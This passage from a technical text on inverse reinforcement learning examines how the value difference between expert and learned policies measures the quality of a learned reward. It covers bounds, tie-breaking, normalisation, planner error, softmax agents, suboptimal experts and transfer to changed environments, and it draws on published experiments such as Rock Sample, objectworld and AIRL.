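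The bound can't be improved much if ε is all we know. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses one of two rooms and stays there forever. The first room gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives 0.82. A learner estimates these rewards as 0.90 and 0.92, so both errors are 0.1 and the bound is 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2. The agent picks the second room, which is worth 8.2 instead of 10, and loses 1.8.

The three-exit example has only one step, so the loss is at most 2ε. N's largest error is 1.5, so its loss could be as high as 3, and it is actually 2. F's largest error is 8, so its loss could be as high as 16, but it is actually 0. A small error therefore guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the error is large.

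This bound is consistent with the earlier example, in which two nearby rewards, (0.01, 0.008, 0) and its negative, sent the robot to opposite exits. No entry differs by more than 0.02, so the bound allows a loss of 0.04. The robot loses only 0.01, but that is all it could have earned. To judge whether ε is small, an experimenter has to compare 2ε/(1 − γ) with how much reward is at stake in the task.

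Lindner and colleagues prove a finer bound, which takes account of where the errors are. They work with tasks of fixed length and no discounting. In outline, they show that

$$\text{loss} \;\leq\; \sum_{s,a} \big(\text{visits under } \pi_E - \text{visits under } \hat\pi\big)\,\big(R(s,a) - \hat R(s,a)\big)$$

where "visits" means the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The reasoning is short. The loss is the same sum with R alone in the second bracket. The matching sum with R̂ alone is never positive, because π̂ earns at least as much as the expert under R̂, so subtracting it can only make the total larger.

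For N, the expert visits exit A once more than the robot does, and exit B once less. The reward errors at these exits are 10 − 9 = 1 and 8 − 9.5 = −1.5, so the bound is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, while the actual loss is 2. For F, the two policies make identical visits, so every term is zero and the bound is exact. Lindner and colleagues point out that an error in a state that is difficult to reach will hardly affect performance. However, this depends on which policy has difficulty reaching the state. If the learned reward is much too high in a state the expert avoids, the learned policy may go there often, and then the error counts in full.

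### Five problems with a known reward

Choi and Kim gave their algorithm an expert's complete policy for each of five small problems and recorded the value difference at the initial belief, first with the true reward and then with the learned one.

| Problem | States | Discount factor | Loss by the true reward | Loss by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| One-dimensional maze | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
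| 5 × 5 grid | 25 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 0.95 | 13.42 | 0 |

The learned reward can differ from the true reward even when the value difference is zero. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward is 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell, and the agent has to visit a priest to find out which is which. The learned reward is instead 1 for every move the expert would make, including the moves towards the priest, and 0 for everything else. Its optimal policy still has the same value as the expert's.

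Rock Sample models a rover on a 4 × 4 map with three rocks. The rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. It can check a rock from a distance with an unreliable sensor. It earns 1 for leaving the map on the right, and loses 100 if it leaves on another side or takes a sample where there is no rock. The expert's policy has a value of 21.11, so a loss of 13.42 is nearly two thirds of that value.

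The zero in the last column means that the expert's policy and the policy the solver returned are equally good under the learned reward, but under the true reward their values differ by 13.42. If the solver had broken the tie the other way, the table would show five zeros. The 13.42 difference therefore depends on both the learned reward and how the solver breaks ties.

Choi and Kim blame their algorithm's preference for wide margins and few non-zero entries. In Rock Sample, that preference led to a reward that failed to separate the expert's policy from a much worse one. They add that their constraints do not guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal, and that numerical errors in the optimisation often matter.

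Their next experiment was closer to ordinary practice. The learner no longer had the expert's policy and had to work from 2,000 sampled trajectories. The reward was now a weighted sum of features, and Choi and Kim varied the features as well as the learning method. These are the true values of the learned policies in Rock Sample, where the expert scores 21.11:

| Features | Margin between values | Margin between feature totals | Projection |
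|---|---|---|---|
| About a dozen, matching the true reward's distinctions | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
| The same with a few redundant ones | 20.83 | 20.62 | 20.16 |
| 1,024, one for each state and action | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

With a dozen well-chosen features, all three methods come within about 5 percent of the expert's value. With 1,024 features, the first method's value falls to −26.42, which is 47.53 below the expert's and worse than if the rover stayed where it is. Choi and Kim describe the other two methods as robustly optimal, but this overstates the results, since those methods lose 16 and 10 percent of the expert's value in the last row.

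The 1,024 features can express the true reward exactly, so the choice of features did not cause the failure. The same method also fell short in Heaven/Hell, scoring 5.70 against the expert's 8.64, although the features there, one per state, were also adequate. Choi and Kim attribute the problem to the method comparing the expert with other policies by their values under its own current weights. Very wrong weights can make two very different policies look almost equally good. The other two methods compare the feature totals μ(π). If two policies have nearly the same totals, their values are close under any weights of moderate size, including the unknown true weights.

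Choi and Kim also plotted the true value after each round of learning. It fluctuates in the early rounds, especially in Tiger and Rock Sample, because a new reward is not guaranteed to be better than the previous one. An experimenter who stopped after a few rounds could therefore report almost any loss. With 1,024 features, the first method took more than eight hours. Across the experiments, about 79 percent of the time was spent on planning, which meant solving for the optimal policies of intermediate rewards.

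### Distance and loss side by side

The earlier examples of misleading distances used a few hand-picked numbers. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report both distance and value difference for the same learned rewards, across several algorithms. They used square grids in which a move goes in a random direction 30 percent of the time. They divided each grid into square regions and drew a weight for each region from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Each training set contained ten trajectories of 50 steps, and γ was 0.99. Each row below is an average over ten training sets on a 24 × 24 grid with 36 regions.

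| Algorithm | Distance from true weights | Value difference |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward, policy-matching likelihood, correct prior | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Most probable reward, Bayesian IRL likelihood, correct prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Average reward, Bayesian IRL likelihood, correct prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Policy matching | 3.77 | 0.15 |
| Most probable reward, Bayesian IRL likelihood, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |
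| Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 0.33 |

The smallest loss occurs at the second-largest distance. The differences among the losses between 0.13 and 0.17 mean little, since each loss is an average over ten training sets, reported without a measure of spread. The loss of 10.74 is large, however. No weight exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 100, and this loss is at least a tenth of what the expert earns.

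Maximum margin planning, which looks for weights that put the expert's policy ahead of all others by a margin, gives an especially clear comparison between distance from the true weights and loss. In all six combinations of grid size and number of regions, its distance is within about 0.1 of that of the second row's method, but its loss is 10 to 67 times as large. With 1,024 regions on a 32 × 32 grid, both methods have a distance of 3.17, but the loss is 8.87 for maximum margin planning and 0.87 for the other method. Choi and Kim attribute the poor results of maximum margin planning to the small amount of training data.

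Scale explains much of the large distances at the bottom of the table. Thirty-six weights with variance 0.1 have a typical length of √3.6, or about 1.9, so a learner that returned only zeros would be about 1.9 from the true weights, closer than the algorithms in the last three rows. The maximum entropy weights are 6.05 away, so they must be at least twice as long as the true ones on average. Lengthening a weight vector does not change its optimal policy. The algorithms with small distances had a prior that kept their weights to the right length, which reduces the distance whether or not the weights point in the right direction.

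The fourth row tests the Bayesian shortcut of using the average reward, which in theory should minimise expected loss. The second row uses the same prior and likelihood but takes the most probable reward, and its loss is lower, 0.16 against 2.21. Choi and Kim offer a chain of five states as an explanation. There, the average reward induces a different action from the expert's in the first state, because the average includes many rewards that the expert's behaviour contradicts. This is consistent with the theory, because the shortcut minimises the loss averaged over the distribution of possible rewards, whereas the experiment measures the loss for the true reward. Part of the gap may also come from the difficulty of computing the average, which needs a long run of random samples. In the other three settings where Choi and Kim tried both, the average was still worse, but by much less (0.54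 against 0.45, for example).

In a second test, two learned reward functions with similar weights led to different behaviour. A simulated racing driver has weights of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for each step at high speed on the track, and reaches the goal in 20 steps on average. These two weights are 0.96 and 0.32 in the average reward, and 1.00 and 0.29 in the most probable reward. Over all five weights, the two learned vectors are about 0.05 apart. The policy from the average reward needs 33 steps to reach the goal, and the policy from the most probable reward needs 25. If the reward for speed is too high relative to the reward for finishing, the driver earns more by continuing to drive. Choi and Kim report step counts for the race but no value difference, so the loss in true reward is unknown.

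### Rewards that no weighted sum can express

Levine and colleagues used the expected value difference to compare algorithms when the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Their "objectworld" is a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of an object of the first colour and within two cells of one of the second colour. The reward is negative if only the first condition holds, and zero otherwise. The features measure the distance to the nearest object of each colour. Being near the first colour can therefore be good or bad depending on the distance to the second, which a fixed weight on each feature cannot represent.

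Levine and colleagues chose to score the optimal deterministic policy for each learned reward. The demonstrations came from a model in which the expert acts partly at random, and only some of the algorithms under test assume that model. Scoring random policies would have put the others at an unfair disadvantage.

Their own method learns a flexible, non-linear function of the features. From 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, it consistently found rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. The maximum entropy method, which uses a weighted sum of the features, improved with more demonstrations but still did worse. The value difference detected the fault in the weighted-sum form because that fault changed what the agent did.

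### Watching a patrol

Arora and colleagues measured the normalised ILE and the share of matching actions in a task where a robot must reach a goal without being seen by two other robots patrolling a hallway. It first watches them from a fixed spot that shows it only part of their route, infers the reward behind their movements, and uses that reward to predict where they will be. The patrol model has 124 states, made up of positions and orientations, and four actions. The true reward gives a weight of 0.57 to moving to a new cell, 0.43 to turning round in one particular region, and zero to the four other turning features.

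They compared a batch learner, which processes all the observations at once, with an incremental one, which updates its reward after each trajectory of five steps. Each point on their charts averages 100 trials, with either 30 or 70 percent of the states visible. The incremental learner is slightly worse at first on both measures, but the two become about equally good as trajectories accumulate, and the incremental learner takes as little as a quarter of the time. The axes for ILE begin at 30 percent, so unless some points lie off the charts, both learners were still losing at least 30 percent of the guards' value at the end.

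Arora and colleagues warn that ILE and the share of matching actions are "not strictly correlated", although one would expect ILE to fall as the share rises. They note that a learned policy can differ from the expert's and still be optimal, a point that came up in the sailing problem, so ILE can be low even when the match is poor. The match in this study should also be read with care because a state counts only if the predictions for both guards are right. If each prediction were right in 90 percent of states, independently of the other, the match would be 81 percent.

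Neither measure explains how often the watching robot got past the guards. With everything visible, the robot with the incremental learner reached its goal unseen in about 65 percent of runs, while the one with the batch learner never did better than 40 percent. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to time, because the batch learner often failed to finish before the deadline. When visibility was low, this happened in more than half of the runs. ILE measures what would be lost if the watcher took over the guards' job, but the watcher here is trying to slip past them, so a slightly worse prediction that arrives in time is more useful to it than a good one that arrives too late.

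They also stop learning once a new session reduces ILE by less than a set amount. They recommend this stopping rule only while developing a method, because computing ILE requires the expert's true policy.

### The measure in a recent study

Xu and colleagues still define the quality of a learned reward by its value difference, in the worst-state version. Their question is which discount factor to use when learning. They let the learner choose its own factor γ̂, which may be lower than the expert's factor γ₀, and always evaluate both policies with the true reward and γ₀. The bound then gains a second term:

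$$\big\lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \big\rVert_\infty \;\leq\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\hat\gamma} + \frac{|\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma|}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward. If the two discount factors are equal, the second term is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one. With γ₀ = 0.99, lowering γ̂ from 0.99 to 0.9 shrinks the first term from 200ε to 20ε, because errors have less time to accumulate. But it raises the second term from 0 to 90R_max, and no policy can be worth more than 100R_max. The bound shows a trade-off between the two kinds of error, but it is much too loose to identify the best γ̂.

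Xu and colleagues ran experiments on two gridworlds and two objectworlds, with γ₀ = 0.99 and two learning algorithms. As a stand-in for the value difference, they counted errors, meaning states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. With little expert data, the number of errors first fell and then rose as γ̂ increased, and the γ̂ with the fewest errors was below 0.99 in all four tasks. The true rewards were available in these simulations, so Xu and colleagues could have computed the value difference itself. The count ignores how much value each error loses, so it remains open whether the γ̂ with the fewest errors also gives the smallest value difference.

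## What can a small value difference hide in the expert's own environment?

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that a reward of zero everywhere fits any expert. Such a reward can still have a value difference of zero. In the three-exit example, the loss was 0, 2 or 10 depending on which exit the planner returned, and it averages 4 if the planner picks one at random.

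### Ties

A tie between only two exits causes a milder form of the same problem. The table compares the zero reward with two others, under three ways of breaking ties.

| Learned reward | Loss, luckiest tie-break | Loss, random tie-break | Loss, unluckiest tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| (0.001, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With lucky tie-breaking, the zero reward looks as good as one that correctly rules out exit C. Random tie-breaking and the worst-case convention of Lindner and colleagues both distinguish the two rewards.

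An experimenter can also calculate the whole range of possible losses. They first solve for the learned reward and delete every action that is not optimal in its state. They then plan twice with the true reward, using only the remaining actions, once to maximise the return and once to minimise it. Every policy built from these actions is optimal for the learned reward, so the two results give the smallest and largest possible loss. In Rock Sample, where a tie produced the loss of 13.42, the range would run from 0 to at least 13.42.

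This range still misses near-ties. The only optimal exit under the reward (0.001, 0, 0) is the right one, so its loss is zero however we break ties. But many planners stop once they are within a set tolerance of the optimum. If that tolerance is 0.01, the planner may return any exit, as it would for the zero reward. Multiplying the learned reward by 10,000 would fix this without adding any information about the expert.

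Zhao and colleagues estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour instead of picking one. The set still includes the reward that is zero everywhere, so anyone who needs a single reward for a robot still has to choose.

### Rare disasters and unreachable states

The choice of norm can matter as much as the choice of tie-break. Suppose a robot can start from any of 1,000 places. Policy X loses 0.1 from each, while Policy Y loses 100 from one and nothing from the other 999.

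| Summary of the losses | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum (p = 1) | 100 | 100 |
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | 3.2 | 100 |
| Largest (p = ∞) | 0.1 | 100 |

If the bad place is at the top of a staircase and the robot falls down it, most people would prefer X, but the average does not distinguish the two policies. If the bad place is a cupboard that the robot never starts from, Y is harmless, but the last two rows make it look far worse than X. Changing p cannot solve both problems, because p only controls how heavily large losses count. The experimenter also has to decide how likely each start is.

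The value function also averages over chance outcomes. If a robot crashes once in a thousand runs from the same starting state, and each crash reduces the return by 100, the value of that state falls by only 0.1. No norm over states can reveal the crash, because each state's value is already an average. This doesn't matter if the standard is expected return, since the true reward already includes a penalty for crashing. But someone who doubts the size of that penalty, or who cares about the worst runs, needs to look at the distribution of returns as well as the mean.

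According to Zhao and colleagues, theorists have not agreed on a metric for IRL. Some earlier work required values to be close in every state, including states that no policy can reach, which suits a learner with a simulator that it can query anywhere. Zhao and colleagues instead weight states by how often a policy visits them. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they define the distance between the true reward R and a learned reward R̂ under a policy π as

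$$d^{\pi}(R,\hat R) = \max_h \; \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi}\,\big| V_h^{\pi}(s_h; R) - V_h^{\pi}(s_h; \hat R) \big|$$

Here V_h is the expected reward from step h onwards under π, and the average is over the states π reaches at that step. The cupboard gets no weight if π never enters it. Both values use the same policy, so the formula measures how much the value of π differs between the two rewards, not how much reward a change of policy would lose.

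A small distance under the expert's policy therefore does not guarantee a small loss. If the expert leaves by exit A, the distance is 0 for F and 1 for N, but N causes a loss of 2. N's exaggerated reward for exit B does not affect the distance, because the expert never goes there.

Zhao and colleagues close this gap by requiring that the learned reward R̂ never exceed the true reward for any state and action. If the expert is optimal and the distance under the expert's policy is ε, exact planning with R̂ then loses at most ε in true value. This is because the learned policy's true value is at least its value under R̂. That value is at least the expert's value under R̂, which is within ε of the expert's true value.

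N breaks the condition because it gives exit B 9.5 instead of 8. F also breaks it, by giving exit C 5 instead of 0, but this does no harm to a robot that picks the best exit, so the condition is stricter than some cases require. A learner can't check the condition directly without the true reward, so Zhao and colleagues' algorithm subtracts from each estimated reward a penalty that is larger where there is less data. They prove that the penalized estimates satisfy the condition with high probability, under their assumptions about the data.

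### Dividing by the optimum or by the range

A loss of 2 could be large or trivial, depending on how much reward is at stake. Dividing the loss by the optimal value does not reliably show which, because adding 100 to every true weight cut N's loss from 20 to 1.8 percent without changing the robot's decision. Subtracting 10 instead makes the optimal value zero, so the percentage is undefined.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues use the gap between the best and worst possible returns instead. Writing J(π) for the expected true return of a policy, the normalised loss is

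$$\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}$$

For N, this is (10 − 8)/(10 − 0), or 20 percent. With 100 added to each true weight, it is (110 − 108)/(110 − 100), also 20 percent. Potential shaping shifts every J by the same amount, so the shift cancels in both differences. Positive scaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, unless all policies earn the same return. In that case it is undefined, and no choice of policy can reduce the return.

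They argue that lost reward should be judged relative to the total reward available. Suppose the exits pay 1,000, 999.99 and 999.98, and the robot takes the last one. Its loss is 0.002 percent when divided by the optimum, but 100 percent when divided by the range between the best and worst exits. The second figure better measures how well the learner understood the task, but it is less useful to someone who is paid in these units and would hardly notice the missing 0.02.

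Dividing by the range also makes the result depend on the worst available policy, even if nobody would follow it. Suppose the room has a fourth exit, over a cliff, with a true reward of −990, and N gives it the same reward. The range grows from 10 to 1,000, and N's loss falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent. The sailing problem's penalty of 100,000 for sailing into the wind would probably have the same effect.

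One could also use a random policy as the baseline. It earns 6 in the original room, so a perfect learner gains 4 over it, and N loses 2 of those 4, or 50 percent. With this baseline, a zero reward with random tie-breaking loses exactly 100 percent, which seems right for a reward with no information. Both 20 and 50 percent are defensible descriptions of N's mistake, so a paper that reports a percentage should also give the returns behind it.

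### When the planner is at fault

In large problems nobody can compute the exact optimal policy, so researchers train a policy with reinforcement learning and evaluate that instead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They warn that it produces false negatives, in which the learned reward matches what the user wants but the training algorithm fails to optimise it.

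Write π̃ for the policy that training actually produces and π̂ for an exactly optimal one. The measured loss then has two parts:

$$V_R^{\pi_E} - V_R^{\tilde\pi} = \underbrace{\big(V_R^{\pi_E} - V_R^{\hat\pi}\big)}_{\text{due to the reward}} + \underbrace{\big(V_R^{\hat\pi} - V_R^{\tilde\pi}\big)}_{\text{due to the planner}}$$

A bad planner can make a good reward look bad, but it can also hide a bad reward, because the planner's contribution to the measured loss can be negative. If a planner is given N and mistakenly returns exit A, the reward contributes a loss of 2 and the planner contributes −2, so the measured loss is zero.

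Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object to the rollout method partly because these two parts are difficult to separate, and also because of the resources it requires. One check that helps is to score both policies by the learned reward. If the expert scores higher than the trained policy, the planner has certainly failed, because it missed a better policy. For example, if a planner is given F and returns exit B, it scores 0 under F while the expert scores 10. Passing this check does not prove that the planner succeeded, since a policy can beat the expert under the learned reward and still be far from optimal.

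The other check is to train a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and the same amount of computation. If that policy also does badly, a poor result for the learned reward is only weak evidence against that reward.

Zhao and colleagues include planner error in their guarantee. If the planner's policy is within ε′ of optimal under the learned reward, the true loss is at most ε + ε′ for an optimal expert. The loss can equal this bound, as with the learned weights (9, 8, 0), which are never above the true ones. An exact planner chooses exit A and loses nothing, but a planner with an error of up to 1 may choose exit B and lose 2, which equals the bound of 1 + 1.

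The loss from a faulty reward also depends on the planner's horizon. The agent that waited forever planned with γ = 0.999, and it lost 5 because its learned reward for waiting was 0.01 too high. If it plans with γ = 0.9 and the same learned reward, waiting forever seems to be worth only 0.1, so it leaves for 5 and loses nothing.

Xu and colleagues deliberately use such settings. They explain that a shorter horizon helps by protecting against overfitting, because a longer horizon gives the learner a larger class of policies to choose from, and scarce data may not pick out the right one. In their bound, the term for errors in the reward shrinks with the square root of the number of observed actions, so halving it takes four times as much data. They recommend learning the discount factor together with the reward, and do so by cross-validation, fitting the learner to part of the expert's data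 and testing it on the rest.

This seems sensible if the aim is a policy that behaves like the expert. But the low value difference is then a result of the reward and the discount factor together. Someone who takes the reward alone and plans with γ = 0.999 may get the agent that never leaves the room.

### Stopping early and training longer

Training usually improves a policy in stages, and the value difference of the optimal policy describes only the last stage. Suppose an agent begins training by choosing the exit with the lowest learned reward, then switches to the next best exit and finally to the one with the highest learned reward.

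| Learned reward | Exits chosen during training | Learned reward earned | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | B, then C, then A | 0, 5, 10 | 8, 0, 10 |
| N | C, then A, then B | 0, 9, 9.5 | 0, 10, 8 |

With F, the agent gets much worse before it gets better, so an engineer who runs out of computing time halfway installs the worst possible policy. With N, the policy is best halfway through, and further training makes it worse. The learned reward rises throughout in both cases, so an engineer can't use it to tell when the policy is getting worse.

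A result in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* resembles the second row. Its experiments trained new policies from different random seeds on reward functions that had been corrected with feedback. The new policies were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic tasks. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the reward learning had used. The good result therefore holds only for a certain amount of optimisation, and the paper recommends keeping the number of steps the same.

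The policy that researchers evaluate may also have been trained alongside the learned reward. Methods that learn from human preferences often alternate between updating the reward and updating a policy, so the reward only has to guide that policy from its current behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that such rewards can fail to train a new policy from scratch. They demonstrated these failures in small tabular tasks and continuous control, and found that their severity can depend on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories are in the training data. They call for more evaluations that retrain a policy. A value difference calculated from the original policy can completely miss a reward's failure to train new ones.

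### Agents that choose by softmax

Some agents never settle on the best action, however long they train. A softmax agent, for example, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), as the Boltzmann expert did. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only changes to a reward that leave such an agent's policy unchanged, so rescaling the reward can change the policy.

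The formula shows why. Shaping lowers the Q of every action in a state by the same amount, which cancels when we turn the exponentials into probabilities. Doubling the reward doubles the gaps between the actions' Q-values, which has the same effect as doubling β. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove the same result for maximum causal entropy agents, which maximise their return plus a bonus for randomness weighted by 1/β. Doubling the reward halves the bonus's weight relative to the return.

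With β = 1, a softmax agent in the three-exit example earns the following true rewards on average:

| Scale of the weights | True reward | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.01 |
| Unchanged | 9.76 | 9.93 | 8.75 |
| Divided by 10 | 7.57 | 6.56 | 7.49 |

At the original scale, the agent does slightly better with F than with the true reward. F values exit A 5 above the next-best exit, compared with 2 under the true reward, so the agent makes fewer mistakes. When we divide the weights by 10, the agent makes many more mistakes, and it starts to matter which wrong exit it takes. With F, it takes exit C more often than exit B, while N ranks C last and gives A and B similar values. N is therefore the better choice for this agent, even though F is better for a robot that always picks the highest number.

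F and N each have the same optimal policy in every row, so the ordinary value difference is always 0 for F and 2 for N. Scoring deterministic policies gave a fair comparison in Levine and colleagues' experiments, but an engineer who plans to run a softmax agent needs to score that agent, at the scale and β it will use.

Ratia and colleagues note that the task determines whether one wants the optimal policy or the expert's distribution over paths. The scale of the learned reward matters when predicting which streets taxi drivers will take, because one needs to know how often they choose the second-best route, but not when programming a taxi to take the best route.

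### Experts who make mistakes

The expert has mostly been a reliable standard so far, but suppose it has never noticed exit A and always leaves by exit B, earning 8. One learner returns a reward that sends the robot to B, and another returns one that sends it to A.

| Robot's exit | True reward earned | Expert minus robot | Absolute difference | Best policy minus robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
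| A | 10 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The robot that copies the mistake has a value difference of zero. The better robot's difference is above zero because Choi and Kim take the absolute value, so it gets the worse score. Comparing each robot with the best available policy puts them in the right order. An experimenter who knows the true reward can report the comparison with the expert to show how well the learner matched the expert, and the comparison with the best policy to show how well it did what the expert wanted.

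Modelling the expert as occasionally random doesn't solve this problem. If the real expert leaves by B every time, a learner using the Boltzmann model will conclude that B is worth more than A, because the model allows for random slips but not for a consistent mistake. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that people's demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so learning algorithms are often misspecified in practice.

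Short-sightedness is another consistent mistake. Suppose an expert can take 5 now or walk for twenty steps to a prize of 10. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, the prize is worth 8.18 at the start. But the expert acts as if the factor were 0.9, which makes the prize worth 1.22, and so takes the 5. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 must infer that the prize is worth at most 6.11. Its robot also takes the 5, so the value difference is zero, but the robot loses 3.18 compared with the best policy.

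A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain the same choice without lowering the value of the prize. The expert's behaviour here does not show which explanation is right. Xu and colleagues also adjust the discount factor, but they assume that the expert is optimal for the true factor and shorten the learner's horizon only because data is scarce.

Weaker experts can be useful if we know roughly how weak they are. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can observe test drivers and young talents as well as professionals. They assume that one expert is optimal and that each of the others falls short of it by at most a known amount ξ, from any starting state. A learned reward must make the optimal expert's policy the best and keep each other expert's shortfall within its limit.

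In the three-exit example, suppose the professional leaves by A, an amateur leaves by B, and we know that the amateur loses at most 2. Any reward that fits both of them must make A worth between 0 and 2 more than B. This rules out F, which makes A worth 10 more than B, although F fits the professional perfectly.

Poiani and colleagues find that an additional expert narrows down the possible rewards most when it behaves very differently from the optimal expert but performs almost as well. An amateur who copies the professional adds nothing, and neither does one whose limit is so loose that no policy could exceed it. A helpful amateur narrows down the rewards only for actions that the amateur takes and the professional does not. Here nobody leaves by exit C, so its reward can be any number up to exit A's. A reward of zero everywhere also remains possible, because the amateur then loses nothing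 and stays within the limit.

Additional experts provide more information, but Poiani and colleagues show that estimating the set of compatible rewards is statistically harder with several experts than with one. The team also needs to know ξ in units of the true reward and which driver is optimal. If the only available expert is the one who never noticed exit A, the method cannot correct the mistake.

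## Does a low value difference carry over to another environment?

A reward with a low value difference in one environment may have a high one in another. Suppose the robot from the three-exit example moves to a room that is identical except that exit A is locked. The best exit is now B, which is worth 8. Under reward F, as we saw earlier, the robot goes to exit C and earns nothing. Under reward N, it goes to B. Locking exit A therefore raises F's value difference from 0 to 8 and lowers N's from 2 to 0.

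Gleave and colleagues made this argument in 2020 using three ranked states. They call such a case a false positive of the rollout method, because watching the agent in the first environment does not reveal that its reward is wrong.

The table gives the true reward lost in each version of the room, compared with the best exit that is still open.

| Locked exit | Best open exit | Loss with F | Loss with N |
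|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0 | 2 |
| A | B | 8 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| C | A | 0 | 2 |

F ranks only one pair of exits wrongly, B and C, while N wrongly ranks B above A. An expert who can always leave by A never has to choose between B and C, so the expert's behaviour provides no evidence about that choice. If A is locked, only the choice between B and C remains. An engineer who knows that all the doors will stay open should still install F. If any one door might be locked, N is safer because it never loses more than 2.

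A test in a second environment is useful only if the agent faces a choice there that it didn't face in the first. When exit B is locked, both rewards look perfect. Gleave and colleagues describe an extreme case where the agent moves to a random state whatever it does. All policies then earn the same return, so every reward has a loss of zero.

### Rewards that contain the old transitions

F fails in the new room because it ranks two outcomes wrongly. A learned reward can also rank every policy correctly in the expert's environment and fail elsewhere, because it contains information about where actions lead in that environment.

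Potential shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities if the reward depends on the actual next state. But many learned rewards depend only on the state and action, so they can contain only the average shaping term, calculated with the transition probabilities T of the expert's environment:

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s)$$

In the expert's environment, this has the same effect as ordinary shaping. Now suppose the transition probabilities change to T′. Adding and subtracting the average potential under T′ gives

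$$\hat R(s,a) = \underbrace{R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T'}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s)}_{\text{true reward, harmlessly shaped}} + \underbrace{\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{T'}\big[\Phi(s')\big]\Big)}_{\text{error}}$$

The error term gives the agent a bonus for any action that used to lead somewhere with a higher potential than it does now.

In the most extreme case, the potential is the expert's optimal value function, V\*. The learned reward is then the advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. The expert's old policy earns 0 at every step, and no policy can earn more. It is therefore optimal for the learned reward in every environment with the same states and actions, even if it is useless there under the true reward.

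For example, a robot at a junction can take the left corridor to a charging room, where it gets a reward of 10, or the right corridor to an empty room, where it gets 0. With γ = 0.9, the junction has an optimal value of 9.

| Situation | True reward | Advantage in the original building |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the left corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the right corridor | 0 | −9 |
| In the charging room | 10 | 0 |
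| In the empty room | 0 | 0 |

Builders then cross the corridors, so that the left one leads to the empty room. Under the true reward, going right is now worth 9 and going left 0. The advantage still gives −9 for going right, so the robot goes left and gets 0 instead of 9. In the original building, using the advantage as the reward gave a value difference of zero.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

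Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a popular type of IRL can learn exactly this kind of reward. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to make its moves harder to tell apart. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as

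$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where f is a learned function. Once the policy matches the expert, the best possible estimate is one half for every move, so f must equal log π(a|s). For a softmax expert with β = 1, that is the advantage.

Their method, AIRL, replaces f with g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where h absorbs the shaping, and keeps only g as the reward. Since g depends only on the state, it cannot give the two corridors different rewards. Fu and colleagues prove that if transitions are deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

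They also state a theorem for more general transitions, which requires that any two states be connected by a chain of links, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. This condition is too weak when transitions are random. Suppose every action in every state leads to the same probability distribution over all states. All the states are then linked, but the expert's actions don't affect what happens next, so we can't learn anything from them about a reward that depends only on the state.

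The paper's transfer experiments, now a historical benchmark, used small simulated bodies. The experimenters trained an expert on the true reward, then learned a reward from the expert's demonstrations while keeping the true reward hidden from the learner. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward in a changed environment. In one task, a point had to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall in training and the right side in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the experimenters disabled and shrank its two front legs for the test.

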